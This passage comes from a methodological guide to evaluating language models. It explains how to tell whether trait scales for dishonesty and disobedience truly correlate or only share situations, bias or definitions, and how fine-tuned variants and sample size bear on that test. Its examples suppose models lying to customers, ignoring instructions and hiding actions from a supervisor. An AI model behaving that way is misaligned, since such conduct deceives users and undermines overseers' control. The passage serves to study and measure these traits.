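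Using the same situations throughout does not remove the false correlation by itself. If two uncorrelated traits each have one item in the same ten situations, their scales have a covariance of 10 × 0.6 = 6 and a variance of 28 each, so they correlate at 0.21, or 0.30 after correction. But the researcher can separate the ten cross-trait pairs of items that share a situation from the 90 that don't.

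The 90 pairs give an estimate of the correlation between the traits without the effect of shared situations. The estimate is the pairs' average correlation divided by the average correlation between items for the same trait in different situations. Another option is to score one trait on five of the situations and the other trait on the remaining five, then swap the halves and average the two results.

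It's best to write a separate item for each trait instead of scoring one answer for several traits. Two scores from the same answer share its random variation as well as its situation. In the original example, scoring the same five answers for both traits would raise the false correlation from 0.375 to 0.40.

### When traits really change together

However, some traits should correlate. Training that makes a model more willing to deceive may also make it more willing to ignore instructions. Definitions can overlap too, since hiding an action from a supervisor is both dishonest and disobedient. If a researcher deletes everything two scales have in common, the scales may no longer show a real relation between the traits.

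This is a good reason to move shared items to new scenes instead of deleting them, as with items in different cells of a grid. If the traits still correlate across different scenes, the original offer can't be the cause of the correlation.

The table shows the average correlations between items to expect under each of four explanations when every trait is tested in every situation. It uses the same variances as before.

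| Explanation | Same trait, different situations | Different traits, same situation | Different traits, different situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated traits, shared reaction to the situation | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Traits that correlate at 0.50, no shared reaction | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Traits that correlate at 0.50, with a shared reaction | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| One trait under two names, with a shared reaction | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

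Dividing the last column by the first gives trait correlations of 0, 0.50, 0.50 and 1. The middle column shows how much the situation adds. A large value there doesn't rule out a real relation between the traits, as the third explanation shows, so only the different-situation pairs can show whether the traits are really related.

Response bias can produce a pattern similar to that of a real relation between two traits, because it also affects answers in different situations. Reverse-keyed items help distinguish bias from a real relation, as they do within a single scale. After reverse-scoring, oppositely keyed items for the two traits should correlate positively if the relation is real and negatively if it comes only from bias.

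When the definitions of two traits overlap, researchers need to check the content of the items. Suppose the definitions of dishonesty and disobedience both include concealment from a supervisor. Researchers can mark the concealment items and calculate the correlation between the traits with and without them, using different situations for each scale both times. If only the concealment items connect the scales, and lying to customers is unrelated to ignoring instructions, the correlation comes mostly from the overlapping definitions. If lying to customers also predicts ignoring instructions, the traits vary together beyond what the definitions share.

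Fine-tuned variants allow a stronger test, because the researcher can choose what to change. For example, one variant could be trained to lie to customers, using examples that contain no supervisors, rules or offers of access. If it then ignores more instructions in situations that weren't in its training, its dishonesty has probably made it less obedient. If its disobedience score rises only in scenes that resemble the training examples, the simpler explanation is that it learned a response to those scenes. Training another variant to ignore instructions and testing it for dishonesty would show whether disobedience also affects honesty.

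Variants that show one trait but not the other are also informative. If several variants often lie but follow instructions across different situations, dishonesty and disobedience are not the same trait, even if they correlate strongly in the whole group.

All of these comparisons need many respondents. With 25 independent models, an observed correlation of 0.375 has a 95% interval from about −0.02 to 0.67. With 80, the interval is about 0.17 to 0.55, which excludes zero but is consistent with anything from a weak to a fairly strong relation. The uncertainty is probably greater for variants of one model. A researcher with only a few models can find shared situations by reading the items, but may be unable to tell from the scores whether the traits are really related.
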